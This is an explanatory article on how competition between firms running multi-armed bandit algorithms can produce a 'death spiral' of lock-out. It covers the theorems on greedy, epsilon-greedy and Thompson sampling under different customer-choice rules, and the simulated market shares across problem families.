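# The death spiral in markets of learning algorithms: how customer data can lock out a competitor

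## What the death spiral is and how learning firms compete for customers

Many online services improve by learning from how their customers respond. A search engine learns from clicks which results to rank first, and a news site learns which headlines people open. More customers give a firm more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more customers. This is called a data feedback loop. In a death spiral, the loop runs in reverse. A firm loses customers, learns more slowly as a result, and loses more customers, until almost all new customers go to a competitor. This end state is called lock-out, and the firm cannot recover from it because it has too few new customers to learn from.

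Aridor, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition*, introduced the name for this loop. They had in mind pairs of firms such as Google Search and Bing, which compete for users and at the same time have to experiment on them. The loop has four steps:

1. A firm tries an option that looks inferior, such as an unproven way of ranking search results, to find out how good it is.
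2. Some of these trials turn out badly, and the firm's reputation dips.
3. Fewer customers choose the firm, so it collects less data.
4. The rival now serves those customers, learns from them and improves faster, which gives the next customers a stronger reason to prefer it.

A firm can enter this loop with a perfectly good method of learning. The cost of an experiment arrives at once, while the benefit arrives later and only if the firm still has customers to use it on. (Insurance economics uses "death spiral" for a different loop, in which rising premiums drive healthy customers out of a plan and the sicker group that remains pushes premiums up again.)

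### Learning by trial: the bandit problem

Computer scientists study this kind of experimenting as the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out at different rates. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a learner has K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner does not know these distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. For a news site, the arms are headlines, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not.

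Because the unchosen arms stay hidden, the learner has to divide its rounds between two uses. Exploitation means picking the arm that looks best on the data so far. Exploration means picking an arm that looks worse now in order to learn about it. Regret measures how well the learner handles the division. Write μ* for the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) for the average reward of the arm picked in round t. Regret after T rounds is then

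R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If a site shows 1,000 visitors a headline that 5% of people click, when another headline would have drawn 7%, its regret is 20 clicks. How regret grows matters most. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing the same amount per customer, but if it grows more slowly, the loss per customer shrinks towards zero.

Three algorithms recur in the research on competing firms. The simplest is the greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm that looks best on the data so far and never explores on purpose. The version in the competition papers, BayesGreedy (BG), starts with a prior (an initial belief about each arm) and picks the arm with the highest expected reward given the prior and the data.

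A greedy learner can get stuck on the worse of two options. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) describe the smallest case in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. Two arms each pay either 0 or 1, and the learner starts with one sample of each. If the better arm returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1, the learner picks the worse arm. Later failures lower that arm's average, but never to 0, because it includes one success. The better arm's average stays at 0, so the learner never tries it again. If the two arms succeed 70% and 50% of the time, the chance of these starting samples is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

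More starting data does not remove the problem. Banihashem and Slivkins, in earlier work with other colleagues, proved that similar failures still have a substantial probability when the learner begins with many samples, and that they also occur when it begins with a prior. Greedy learning can do very well when customers differ enough that serving them produces varied data anyway, or when very many arms are close to the best. But with a handful of unrelated arms, as in the models of competition, some chance of permanent failure is typical.

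The epsilon-greedy algorithm (BEG in the papers) works like the greedy algorithm, except that it picks an arm at random in a small share of rounds. This share is 5% in the simulations of competing firms. Thompson sampling (TS) picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. For each arm, it draws a possible average reward from the current probability distribution of that reward, then picks the arm with the highest draw.

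*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows how the greedy algorithm, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling differ. Suppose a learner has tried arm A 1,000 times with 600 successes, arm B 1,000 times with 400 successes, and arm C only 5 times with 2 successes. The greedy algorithm picks A and will probably keep picking it for ever, because A's average will hardly change, so it is unlikely to find out whether C is better. Epsilon-greedy splits the trials that do not go to A equally between B and C, which wastes half of them because B has practically no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks A about 82% of the time, C about 18% and B almost never.

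In the same example, exploring lowers the next customer's expected reward. C's expected reward is about 0.43 and A's is 0.60, so the next customer of a firm that runs Thompson sampling can expect about 0.03 less than the next customer of a greedy firm. For epsilon-greedy with a 5% exploration share, the difference is about 0.006. Thompson sampling learns most efficiently of the three algorithms, but at this point it gives the next customer the lowest expected reward.

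Over a long enough run without a competitor, Thompson sampling ranks first, epsilon-greedy second and the greedy algorithm last. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret over T rounds grows at worst like √T for Thompson sampling, T^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy and T for greedy. At a million customers these are 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Slivkins's T^(2/3) bound is for a version of epsilon-greedy that explores less over time. If a firm keeps exploring in 5% of rounds, its regret also grows in proportion to T, though usually at a much lower rate than that of a greedy firm stuck on a bad arm.

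Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) tested the ranking by simulation in *Competing Bandits*, using ten arms and 1,000 random sets of average rewards for each type of problem, and found the expected order. The order holds only in the long run, and an algorithm that ends up ahead can be behind at the start. A firm without a competitor loses some reward from a poor start but no data, because its customers keep coming.

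### Two firms and one stream of customers

When a learning firm has a competitor, its customers may stop coming. Most of the bandit research on this question uses a model with two firms (called principals in the papers) and T customers (called agents), who arrive one at a time. Each customer chooses a firm, the firm picks an arm for that customer, and the customer receives a reward of 1 or 0 and leaves for good. Both firms have the same arms with the same average rewards, which neither firm knows at the start.

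A firm sees only its own customers' rewards and does not observe when a customer chooses its rival. Its algorithm therefore advances one step only when a customer chooses the firm. After 1,000 customers, one firm may have learned from 900 of them and the other from 100, so the second firm's product is what its algorithm can produce from 100 observations.

Before the first customer arrives, each firm commits to one algorithm, which it keeps to the end. Each firm tries to maximize its expected market share, the number of customers who choose it. The algorithm does not react to market share or to anything the rival does. Aridor and Mansour's group defend this as realistic because exploration is hard to deploy even in simple forms, a rival's methods are usually not public, and market share can change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. But the assumption rules out a response available to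 real firms, which could suspend their experiments for a while if they saw customers leaving.

Firms in the model do not charge prices, so the model suits free services funded by advertising. Each customer chooses a firm once and cares only about their own reward from that choice.

Customers choose a firm by estimating what each will deliver, and the researchers model these estimates one way in proofs and another in simulations. In the proofs, customers know which algorithms the firms run, the prior on the arms and their own place in the queue, but they see no record of how either firm has performed. They calculate the expected reward from each firm, so they can rate a firm lower simply because they know its algorithm will be exploring when their turn comes.

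In the simulations, customers know none of this and choose a firm by its reputation score, the average reward of its last 100 customers. Each firm serves some customers before the competition opens, a period called the warm start, so that both begin with a score. There are two versions because the first would take too long to simulate at a useful scale, and the second appears too complicated to analyse mathematically.

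The last part of the setup is how customers act on the two estimates. For example, a customer might expect 0.61 from one firm and 0.60 from the other.

- Under HardMax, every customer goes to the firm that looks better, however small the difference. The firm at 0.61 gets this customer for certain, as it would with a lead of 0.90 to 0.10. Ties go to a coin toss.
- Under HardMax with random customers, a fixed share of customers ignore the estimates and toss a coin, and the rest follow HardMax. If the share is 10%, the firm at 0.61 gets the customer with a chance of 95% and its rival with a chance of 5%.
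- Under SoftMax, the chance of choosing a firm rises smoothly with its apparent advantage, starts from one half when the two look equal, and never reaches 0 or 1. If the chance rises by half a percentage point for each 0.01 of advantage, the firm at 0.61 gets the customer with a chance of 50.5%.

The coin-tossers represent people who do not know or care about a firm's reputation. SoftMax can also describe a mixed population, in which some customers notice small differences in quality and others notice only large ones.

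These rules determine what happens to a firm that has fallen behind. Under HardMax in the simulated version, the trailing firm gets no customers, so its algorithm stops learning and its reputation score freezes at its last value. It can return only if the leader's score drops to that level. If 10% of customers choose at random, the trailing firm still gets about one customer in twenty, or about 100 observations over 2,000 customers, which it can use to improve while it is behind. Under SoftMax, a firm that is slightly behind loses almost no customers.

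### Where the model and the name come from

Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017), in *Competing bandits*, built the two-firm model with its three choice rules and proved the first theorems about it. The paper appeared in the 2018 proceedings of the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference, so later work cites it as Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2018). It describes how exploration drives users away and leaves a firm with nobody to learn from, but it doesn't use the phrase "death spiral". Aridor and colleagues introduced the phrase in their 2019 simulation paper, which replaced the customers' calculations with reputation scores. The two groups, which both included Slivkins and Wu, combined the theory and the simulations in a 2020 manuscript. The journal version, *Competing Bandits* by Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2025), appeared in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation* in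 February 2025.

Whether the loop should worry anyone outside the model depends on whether a trailing firm can catch up. Several economists, including Hal Varian when he was chief economist at Google, have argued that data bring diminishing returns. A learner's hundredth observation teaches it more than its ten-thousandth, so a firm that is behind gains more from each customer than the leader does, and the gap should tend to close. In the joint manuscript, Aridor and colleagues reply that this argument considers a learner in isolation, whose data arrive whatever it does. A trailing firm may well have more to gain from the next customer, but under competition it has to win that customer first.

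Both points can be true. Which one prevails depends on how many customers the trailing firm keeps getting, and for how long, compared with how many it needs to catch up. The question for the theorems, simulations and data from real services is therefore when a small early gap between two learning firms becomes permanent.

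## What has been proved about lock-out between two learning firms

The proofs, by Mansour and colleagues, cover the version of the two-firm model in which customers see no results and calculate what to expect from each firm's algorithm (Theorems 4.2 to 4.19 in the later joint manuscript with Aridor). Whether an early gap lasts depends on how sharply customers react to it. If everyone follows the firm that looks better, a gap of any size is permanent. If some customers choose at random, a firm with a much better algorithm always catches up, but a firm with a slightly better one can still lose for good.

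### What customers can work out about a firm

Because customers see no results, a firm looks the same to them whether its experiments have gone well or badly. They can only calculate the reward that its algorithm gives its nth customer on average, over everything the prior allows. For the proofs, each algorithm therefore comes down to a single curve of expected reward against customers served. Bayesian instantaneous regret (BIR) is the distance between that curve and the best achievable reward:

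BIR(n) = E[average reward of the best option] − E[reward of the firm's nth customer],

where E stands for the average over the prior. Ordinary regret adds up the losses of all customers so far, while BIR is the expected loss of one customer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, BIR falls like n^(−1/2) for Thompson sampling and like n^(−1/3) for an epsilon-greedy algorithm that explores less over time. For the greedy algorithm it often levels off above zero.

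One small example illustrates most of the theorems. Option A has the prior Beta(3,2) and option B has Beta(1,1.2). A Beta(a,b) prior is a belief about a success rate, with mean a/(a+b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. So A starts with a mean of 0.6 and B with a mean of about 0.455. A firm that knew the true success rates would give its customers 0.681 on average, because B is sometimes the better option. A greedy firm gives its first customer option A, whose expected reward is 0.6, so its BIR at that point is about 0.081. The theorems assume that no two options ever have exactly the same expected reward. A tiny random change to B's prior parameters guarantees this without changing the figures above.

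Several of the theorems also require an algorithm to be monotone, meaning that its expected reward never falls, and its BIR never rises, as it serves more customers. The joint manuscript mistakenly calls the BIR of such an algorithm "non-decreasing", while the 2017 paper correctly has "non-increasing". The condition is mild. The greedy algorithm meets it, epsilon-greedy meets it if its exploration share never rises, and Thompson sampling meets it if the prior treats the options as independent.

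### When every customer follows the better-looking firm

Suppose both firms face options A and B, customers follow HardMax, and a fair coin toss breaks ties. One firm is greedy. The other gives its first customer A and its second customer B, to learn about B, and is greedy from then on. Each firm's customers can expect the following rewards.

| Customer of the firm | Greedy firm | Experimenting firm |
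|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2nd | 0.600 | 0.455 |
| 3rd | 0.605 | 0.623 |

The greedy firm gives its second customer A even if A failed for the first, because one failure only lowers A's mean to 0.5. It switches to B after two failures, so its third customer can expect slightly more than 0.6. The experimenting firm's second customer can expect about 0.145 less than the greedy firm's, but its third can expect more, because the firm has by then seen a result from both options.

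The experimenting firm never gets that third customer. Customer 1 sees no difference between the firms and tosses a coin. Customer 2 does not know how the coin fell, so each firm seems equally likely to have served customer 1. The greedy firm offers 0.6 either way. The experimenting firm offers 0.6 if customer 2 is its first customer and 0.455 if customer 2 is its second, an average of about 0.527, so customer 2 goes to the greedy firm. When customer 3 chooses, the greedy firm has served one more customer and its expected offer has risen slightly to 0.603. The experimenting firm has served nobody new, so its expected offer is still 0.527. Every later customer faces the same choice and also goes to the greedy firm.

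Mansour and colleagues proved that this always happens, in three steps.

1. Lemma 4.4 concerns the experiment itself. Up to its n0-th customer, the second firm's algorithm matches the greedy one, so the two would have the same data. The greedy algorithm then picks the option with the highest expected reward. The other algorithm picks something else with positive probability, so its n0-th customer expects strictly less.
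2. Lemma 4.5 is the "sudden-death" property. Suppose that firm 1 runs a monotone algorithm and that one customer expects strictly more from it than from firm 2. That customer chooses firm 1, which then looks at least as good to the next customer. Firm 2 has no new data and looks exactly as it did before. So the next customer also chooses firm 1, and so does everyone after.
3. Theorem 4.2 joins the two. If firm 1 is greedy and firm 2 departs from greedy at its step n0, then all customers from round n0 on choose firm 1.

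Customers do not know how many people each firm has served, which complicates the link between the lemmas. Before round n0 the firms look identical, so each customer chooses by tossing a coin. Customer n0 would be experimented on only if every earlier customer had chosen firm 2, which has a probability of 1 in 2^(n0−1). The expected loss from choosing firm 2 is therefore the planned loss multiplied by that probability. If firm 2 plans to give up 0.1 on its eleventh customer, customer 11 sees a gap of about 0.0001 between the firms, which is enough to end the competition under HardMax.

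The firm in Theorem 4.2 also loses its customers before it runs the experiment. By round n0 it has served at most n0 − 1 people, so it never reaches its n0-th customer. Its rival wins because customers know the firm plans to experiment, whereas in the death spiral that Aridor and colleagues describe, bad trials damage a firm's reputation. Both share the second half of the loop, in which a firm without customers cannot improve. The theorems also hold when customers share a mistaken belief about the algorithms, so a firm that everyone wrongly expects to experiment would be locked out too.

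This gives each firm a strong reason to be greedy. A greedy firm gets at least half of the customers on average whatever its rival does, and no other algorithm does better against any given rival. It follows that the competition has exactly one Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm can improve on alone), in which both firms are greedy. Neither firm is locked out in that equilibrium, because the two always look identical, each customer picks one at random with equal odds, and each firm ends with about half of the market. Customers lose out, because both learners are greedy and either may settle on the worse option for ever. So under HardMax the threat of lock-out deters both firms from exploring, and only a firm that explores anyway can be locked out.

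### When customers slightly favour one firm

The split between two greedy firms depends on a fair coin breaking ties. If ties always go to firm 1, perhaps because it is the default on people's phones, firm 1 can win every customer without learning anything (Theorem 4.6). It only has to offer everyone the option with the highest mean under the prior. Firm 2 can at best match that offer to customer 1, so firm 1 wins that customer, and firm 2 never gets the data to offer something better.

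Theorem 4.7 shows that if ties go to firm 1 with any probability above one half, firm 1 can win all but the first few customers by running the greedy algorithm, whatever firm 2 does. The only condition is that the greedy algorithm must at some point have a reason to switch away from its starting option.

In the example with options A and B, a slight preference for one of two identical firms is enough to lock out the other. Suppose both firms are greedy and ties go to firm 1 in 51% of cases. Customers 1 and 2 expect a reward of 0.6 from either firm, so the tie-breaking rule decides their choices. Customer 3 knows that a firm which has served two people will have switched to B if both trials of A failed, which makes its third customer's expected reward 0.005 higher. Firm 1 has served both earlier customers with a probability of 26.0%, and firm 2 with a probability of 24.0%. Multiplying the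 2-point difference by 0.005 gives firm 1 an advantage of 0.0001 in expected reward. Customer 3 therefore chooses firm 1, and by the sudden-death property so does every later customer.

This is the closest the theorems come to lock-out through a small early gap. Its weak point is that customers must notice and act on a difference of one part in ten thousand.

### When some customers choose at random

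Under HardMax with random customers, a firm that is behind still gets data because some customers choose by coin toss. The smallest chance a firm has of getting any one customer is called e. If 10% of customers toss a coin, e is 0.05.

Theorem 4.8 gives a condition under which the better learner is certain to take the lead. Firm 1 must satisfy

BIR₁(e·n/2) < ½ · BIR₂(n) for every n from some n0 on.

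Firm 1's regret must be less than half of firm 2's, even when firm 1 has learned from only e·n/2 customers and firm 2 from n. If both algorithms are also monotone, then after n0 rounds every customer chooses firm 1 with probability 1 − e, the highest possible.

The proof takes the worst case for firm 1. After n rounds, the coin-tossers alone will have brought it about e·n customers. By a standard bound on sums of random variables, the chance that they brought fewer than half that many is at most exp(−e·n/12). Firm 2 has served at most n customers. Even if firm 1 has served only e·n/2 customers and firm 2 has served n, the condition puts firm 1 ahead by at least half of firm 2's regret. A further condition, BIR₂(n) > 4·exp(−e·n/12), makes that lead larger than the error from the unlikely case in which firm 1 got fewer than e·n/2 customers.

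How long firm 1 has to wait can be calculated for typical algorithms. Take BIR₁(n) = n^(−1/2), roughly the rate of Thompson sampling, and BIR₂(n) = n^(−1/3), the rate of epsilon-greedy. The condition becomes

(2/e)^(1/2) · n^(−1/6) < ½, or n > 64·(2/e)³.

This is 512,000 rounds at e = 0.1 and about 4.1 million at e = 0.05. The technical condition holds much earlier, after about 400 rounds at e = 0.1.

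The theorem guarantees the result after these points, but the lead may well change hands much sooner. Most of the wait comes from two safety margins in the proof. Assuming that only half of the expected customers arrive multiplies the figure by 8, and requiring firm 1's regret to fall to half of firm 2's multiplies it by 64. Without these margins, firm 1's regret would drop below firm 2's after about 1/e³ rounds, which is 1,000 at e = 0.1 and 8,000 at e = 0.05. With or without them, halving the share of coin-tossers makes the wait eight times as long. In the group's simulations with 10% coin-tossers, Thompson sampling has more than half of the market against the greedy algorithm by round 10,000. A service with very few coin-tossers could go out of business before its better algorithm took the lead, even though in theory it would have won.

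If the firms choose from a fixed menu of algorithms and one dominates all the others in the sense of Theorem 4.8, both firms choose it when the competition is long enough. Mansour and colleagues had in mind a choice between broad types, such as epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. The result fails once firms can also make small adjustments.

The adjustment that breaks it is simple. Take any monotone algorithm that explores. Build a modified version that runs the original for a share 1 − p of its customers and gives the rest whichever option looks best on the original's data. The modified version throws away the results from those greedy choices, so it learns more slowly per customer than the original. By Theorem 4.10 it nevertheless beats the original, provided that

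(1 − e)(1 − p) > e.

From the round in which the original first explores, each customer picks the modified version with probability 1 − e.

Suppose that e = 0.1 and p = 0.5. The modified version is slightly less likely to experiment on the customer in that round, so it looks slightly better and wins all customers who do not toss a coin. It now has 90% of the market and runs the original algorithm on half of these customers, 45% of the total. The firm with the unmodified original has 10% of the market, so the modified version gathers useful data 4.5 times as fast. The modified version also gives its other customers a greedy choice, which is never worse on average than the original's choice, and its lead is permanent. At e = 0.1 the condition allows any p below about 0.89, so even a firm that runs the original algorithm on only one customer in five would win.

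Theorem 4.10 does not contradict Theorem 4.8, because the original algorithm's regret is not low enough to dominate the modified version's. Together, the theorems show that a trailing firm overcomes an early gap if its algorithm is much better. If its algorithm is only slightly better, the leader's extra customers may keep it behind permanently, even when some customers choose between the firms at random.

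If firms can adjust their exploration by small amounts, a firm that explores at all can lose most of the market to a rival that explores a little less. The only possible equilibrium is therefore for both firms to use the greedy algorithm. But when that algorithm learns poorly, as it usually does with a handful of unrelated options, a firm can profit over a long competition by switching to Thompson sampling, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

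### When customers react gradually

With SoftMax customers, the better algorithm wins under a much weaker condition. Firm 1 needs constants α and β, which can be as small as one likes, such that

BIR₁((1 − β)·n) < (1 − α) · BIR₂(n) for every n from some n0 on.

Suppose that both firms' regret falls like n^(−1/2) but firm 1's is always 30% lower. Firm 1 meets this condition. It does not come close to the condition of Theorem 4.8, which at e = 0.1 would require its regret to be about 89% lower. Under the weaker condition, and similar technical assumptions, Theorem 4.19 states that every customer after some round t0 chooses firm 1 with a probability of at least

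½ + ¼ · c · α · BIR₂(t),

where c is the lowest rate at which the chance of being chosen rises with a firm's advantage, for small advantages.

In the proof, firm 1 may start badly, with only its minimum share of customers, but these are enough for its regret to shrink towards zero. Once its regret is small, firm 2 cannot be far ahead of it, so customers divide almost evenly. After this has gone on for a long time, the two firms have served nearly the same number of people. The condition then applies, and firm 1 pulls slightly ahead.

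The better firm's lead is small. Suppose the firms' regrets are again n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3), and a customer's chance of choosing a firm rises by half a percentage point for each 0.01 of advantage. After a million customers, divided about equally, the firms' expected rewards differ by about 0.011. The better firm then gets the next customer with a probability of about 50.6%, though the theorem guarantees only about 50.05%. This advantage shrinks as both firms approach the best option. A rival stuck on an option 0.05 worse than the best would still attract about 47.5% of customers.

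So lock-out cannot happen under SoftMax, because of its assumption about customers rather than the data. By definition, SoftMax gives every firm a minimum share and divides the market nearly equally between firms of nearly equal quality. Given these theorems, the question for any real service is less about the learning algorithm than about how many customers would leave over a difference in quality they can barely see.

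### Competition and innovation as an inverted U

Economists have long discussed whether competition makes firms innovate. A common view, which goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), is that innovation follows an inverted U, highest at a moderate level of competition and lower at both extremes. Mansour and colleagues interpret their theorems this way, counting the adoption of a better learning algorithm as innovation and measuring competition by how sharply customers react to differences between the firms.

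If all customers choose at random, each firm gets half of the market whatever it does, so it has no reason to adopt a better algorithm. At the other extreme, under HardMax, both firms choose the greedy algorithm. Between these extremes, firms adopt the better algorithm on a menu if it dominates strongly enough. HardMax with some random customers requires strong dominance, while under SoftMax weak dominance is enough.

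The downward side of the U is usually explained by fierce competition leaving too little profit to repay research. In the two-firm model, a better algorithm costs nothing, but firms still avoid it because exploring makes them look worse to the next customer.

The same shape appears within HardMax with random customers as the share of coin-tossers changes. Suppose a million customers will arrive, both firms have regret n^(−1/3), and one considers switching to an algorithm with regret n^(−1/2). If it does not switch, it can expect 500,000 customers. The table gives the number that Theorem 4.8 guarantees on average if it does switch, counting only the firm's minimum share until the guarantee takes effect.

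| Customers who toss a coin | Rounds until the guarantee takes effect | Customers guaranteed, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,096,000 | 50,000 |
| 20% | 512,000 | 490,000 |
| 40% | 64,000 | 762,000 |
| 60% | 19,000 | 692,000 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 598,000 |
| 100% | – | 500,000 |

With few coin-tossers, the better algorithm takes too long to catch up, while with very many it catches up quickly but has few customers left to win. The exact peak means little because the guarantee is so cautious, but the two effects do work against each other.

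The ordering from HardMax with random customers to SoftMax is less well supported because it compares two sufficient conditions. A weaker sufficient condition does not prove that firms adopt better algorithms more often. Competition also varies only through customer behaviour, since there are always two firms, so the results do not directly show whether a market with more firms would learn better. The result for random choice depends on firms caring only about how many customers they have. If a firm earns more when its customers are better served, a monopolist wants the best algorithm, and it learns faster than two firms that divide the data.

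### Visible results, prices and firms that react

The proofs rely on customers not seeing any results, which is also their least realistic assumption. A greedy firm therefore keeps all of its customers even if it has settled on the worse option, because nobody can tell. In a real market, customers would notice bad service, and a firm that had explored well might win its customers back. Mansour and colleagues called it a major open question whether a model with visible results could be analysed at all. They suggested an idealised version in which each customer learns each firm's exact expected reward before choosing, but thought even that would be very hard to analyse.

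A firm can be locked out even when customers can see its past results. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a different kind of market, where the firms do not learn. Customers see feedback from earlier customers and pay to check whether a firm suits them before they buy. Each firm has a fixed chance of passing each check. Customers start with the most promising firm and ignore any firm whose expected value is below the cost of checking it.

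Suppose that a good caterer is worth $100 to the customers who value one most and charges $20, and that checking its menu and dates costs $5. Customers believe that 20% of checks succeed and that half of the caterers who pass will satisfy them. In the model's formula, the caterer's net value to these customers is 100 × 0.5 − 20 − 5/0.2 = $5, so they check it. If a run of bad luck lowers the estimated pass rate to 15%, the net value falls to −$3.33. Customers then stop checking the caterer, so no new feedback arrives and the estimate stays too low permanently.

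Lucier and colleagues proved that cheaper checks reduce this problem in the long run. More thorough checks can make it worse if customers learn that a firm failed but not which check it failed. In this model the customers stop learning, while in the bandit model the firm does, but in both a firm that deserves customers gets none.

The firms in the theorems also charge no prices. In the example with options A and B, a discount worth a little over 0.073 would have won customer 2 for the experimenting firm, and its third customer would have been better off there than with the greedy rival. Mansour and colleagues suggest in the joint manuscript that firms able to set prices might pay early customers to accept experiments and so avoid the death spiral. The theorems do not show whether the rival would match the discount.

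Finally, firms in the theorems commit to an algorithm before the first customer arrives, and customers never return. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2024) drops both assumptions. In its model, two content platforms learn the tastes of a single user, who moves between them at will. Each platform plays its best response to the other, and the user also plans ahead, weighing a worse recommendation now against better ones later.

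Competition again makes the platforms explore less, and they recommend less niche content than a monopolist would. But they do not become greedy unless the user cares only about the next recommendation, in which case the greedy algorithm is the best choice for both. How far they look ahead depends on the user's patience rather than their own, because an impatient user would leave a platform that experimented too much.

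That limiting case matches the HardMax result, in which each customer arrives once and has no stake in what the firm learns. This suggests that Theorem 4.2 depends less on competition itself than on customers gaining nothing from the firm's experiments. A daily user of a music service benefits from its experiments and may forgive some bad songs, but a search user whose clicks mainly improve other people's results has less reason to forgive bad ones. But the model of Cao and colleagues leaves out learning across users, so it cannot show whether a platform with more users would widen its lead over a smaller one.

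## Which algorithm loses the market in simulation

Customers in the simulations, unlike those in the theorems, can see how well each firm has recently done. A firm that explores still often loses most of the market to a greedy rival, but the result depends on the kind of problem the firms are learning and on how many customers each has served before competition begins.

### How the simulated market works

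Both firms have the same ten options. Each firm first serves 20, 250 or 500 customers as a warm start. Then 2,000 more customers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the firm with the higher reputation score (the HardMax rule). After a warm start of 20 customers, each firm's score is based on only 20 rewards.

Aridor and colleagues chose a window of 100 rewards because shorter windows made the results too noisy and longer ones made no important difference. They ran 2,000 rounds so that the algorithms would be close to levelling off but still learning.

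The greedy algorithm, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all start from the belief that each option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The researchers call this a "fake" prior because it does not describe the problems the firms face. In the theorems, a greedy firm knows the true prior.

The success rates of the ten options come from one of three families of problems:

- In Needle-in-Haystack, one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other nine succeed 50% of the time.
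- In Uniform, each option's success rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 25% and 75%.
- In Heavy-Tail, each success rate comes from a Beta(0.6, 0.6) distribution, which favours the extremes. About 18% of options succeed more than 90% of the time, and another 18% succeed less than 10% of the time. Among ten options, the chance that at least one exceeds 90% is about 86%.

For each family, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of success rates. They also fixed in advance the reward that each option would give in each round, so every pair of algorithms faced the same success rates and the same random rewards. With nine pairs and three warm starts, there were 27,000 simulated markets per family, which took about ten hours on 12 processor cores.

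### Market shares when both firms start together

The table gives the average share of the 2,000 customers won by the first-named algorithm, as reported in the joint manuscript by Mansour and colleagues. The margins of error are between 0.01 and 0.03. The figures in the 2019 paper differ from these by at most 0.04. When both firms run the same algorithm, each gets half of the customers on average.

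| Problem family | Warm start | Thompson sampling against greedy | Thompson sampling against epsilon-greedy | Greedy against epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-Tail | 20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Heavy-Tail | 250 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Heavy-Tail | 500 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Uniform | 20 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 250 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Uniform | 500 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
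| Needle-in-Haystack | 20 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 250 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 500 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

An average share of 0.31 can come from markets that each go almost entirely to one firm or the other. In another run of the same Heavy-Tail contest, the firm running Thompson sampling had an average share of 0.29, with a variance of 0.20 across the simulated markets. The largest variance possible with that average is 0.206, which would require each market to go entirely to one firm. So the firm running Thompson sampling won nearly every customer in about three markets out of ten and almost none in the rest.

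With a warm start of 20, the Heavy-Tail results exactly reverse the long-run ranking of the algorithms. Greedy beats epsilon-greedy, and both beat Thompson sampling, which loses a lot of reward by exploring when it has ten options and little data. Suppose that a firm's current option has succeeded for all nine customers who received it, and the firm has not tried the other nine options. The current option's expected reward is 10/11, or about 0.91, and a greedy firm gives it to the next customer. Thompson sampling gives the next customer an untried option with probability 9/19, or 47%. An untried option has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the next customer's expected reward is about 0.72. Under epsilon-greedy it is 0.89.

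Greedy learning also does well early on because bad options in Heavy-Tail are very bad. An option that succeeds 10% of the time will probably fail with its first customer, and the greedy firm then moves to an untried one. The firm never leaves an option whose successes outnumber its failures from the first customer onwards. For an option that succeeds with probability p > 1/2, the chance of this is 2p − 1. The chance is 80% for an option that succeeds 90% of the time, so the firm often finds an excellent option quickly and keeps it. But it is 40% for an option that succeeds 70% of the time, and a firm that settles there will never find a better one.

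A longer warm start lets Thompson sampling get through its early trials, when exploring hurts its results, before customers compare the firms. With a warm start of 500 customers per firm, it wins 75% of the Heavy-Tail market against greedy. Its share of the Uniform market rises less, from 44% to 58%, because the options differ less, which makes both the losses and the gains from exploring smaller.

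On Needle-in-Haystack, Thompson sampling wins whatever the warm start. Against greedy, it takes 68% of the market after a warm start of 20 customers and 65% after one of 500. Mansour and colleagues suggest that it identifies the best option faster, and that no option is bad enough for exploring to lose much reward. In fact, exploring loses no reward until a firm finds the needle, since the other nine options are equally good. After that, each wasted trial lowers expected reward by 0.2.

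### Why average quality does not predict the winner

In the simulations, an algorithm that has the higher average reputation when it runs alone can still lose the competition, even after the longest warm start tested. On Heavy-Tail problems, epsilon-greedy ends up with a higher average reputation than greedy, yet greedy wins between 56% and 63% of the customers at all three warm starts. In a longer competition with 5,000 customers and only three options, greedy still wins about 60% at every warm start.

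The average is misleading because greedy learning typically either finds the best option and stays with it or gets stuck on a worse one. After 500 customers on Needle-in-Haystack problems, the reputation scores of greedy firms cluster around two values, while those of firms running Thompson sampling have a single peak. A greedy firm that has found the best option does slightly better than a firm running Thompson sampling, which still tries other options on some customers, but a greedy firm that is stuck does much worse.

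Suppose greedy leads Thompson sampling by 0.01 on 60 of 100 problems and trails it by 0.15 on the other 40. Thompson sampling is then ahead by 0.054 on average. But customers under HardMax respond only to which firm is ahead, not by how much, so greedy wins the market on the 60 problems where it leads.

Epsilon-greedy is at a particular disadvantage because it never stops exploring. If the best Heavy-Tail option succeeds about 94% of the time and the ten options average 50%, picking at random for 5% of customers permanently lowers the firm's average reward by about 0.02. A greedy firm that has found the best option loses no reward to exploration, and a firm using Thompson sampling loses less and less over time. This probably explains why, after a long warm start, Thompson sampling wins 90% of the Heavy-Tail market against epsilon-greedy but only 75% against greedy.

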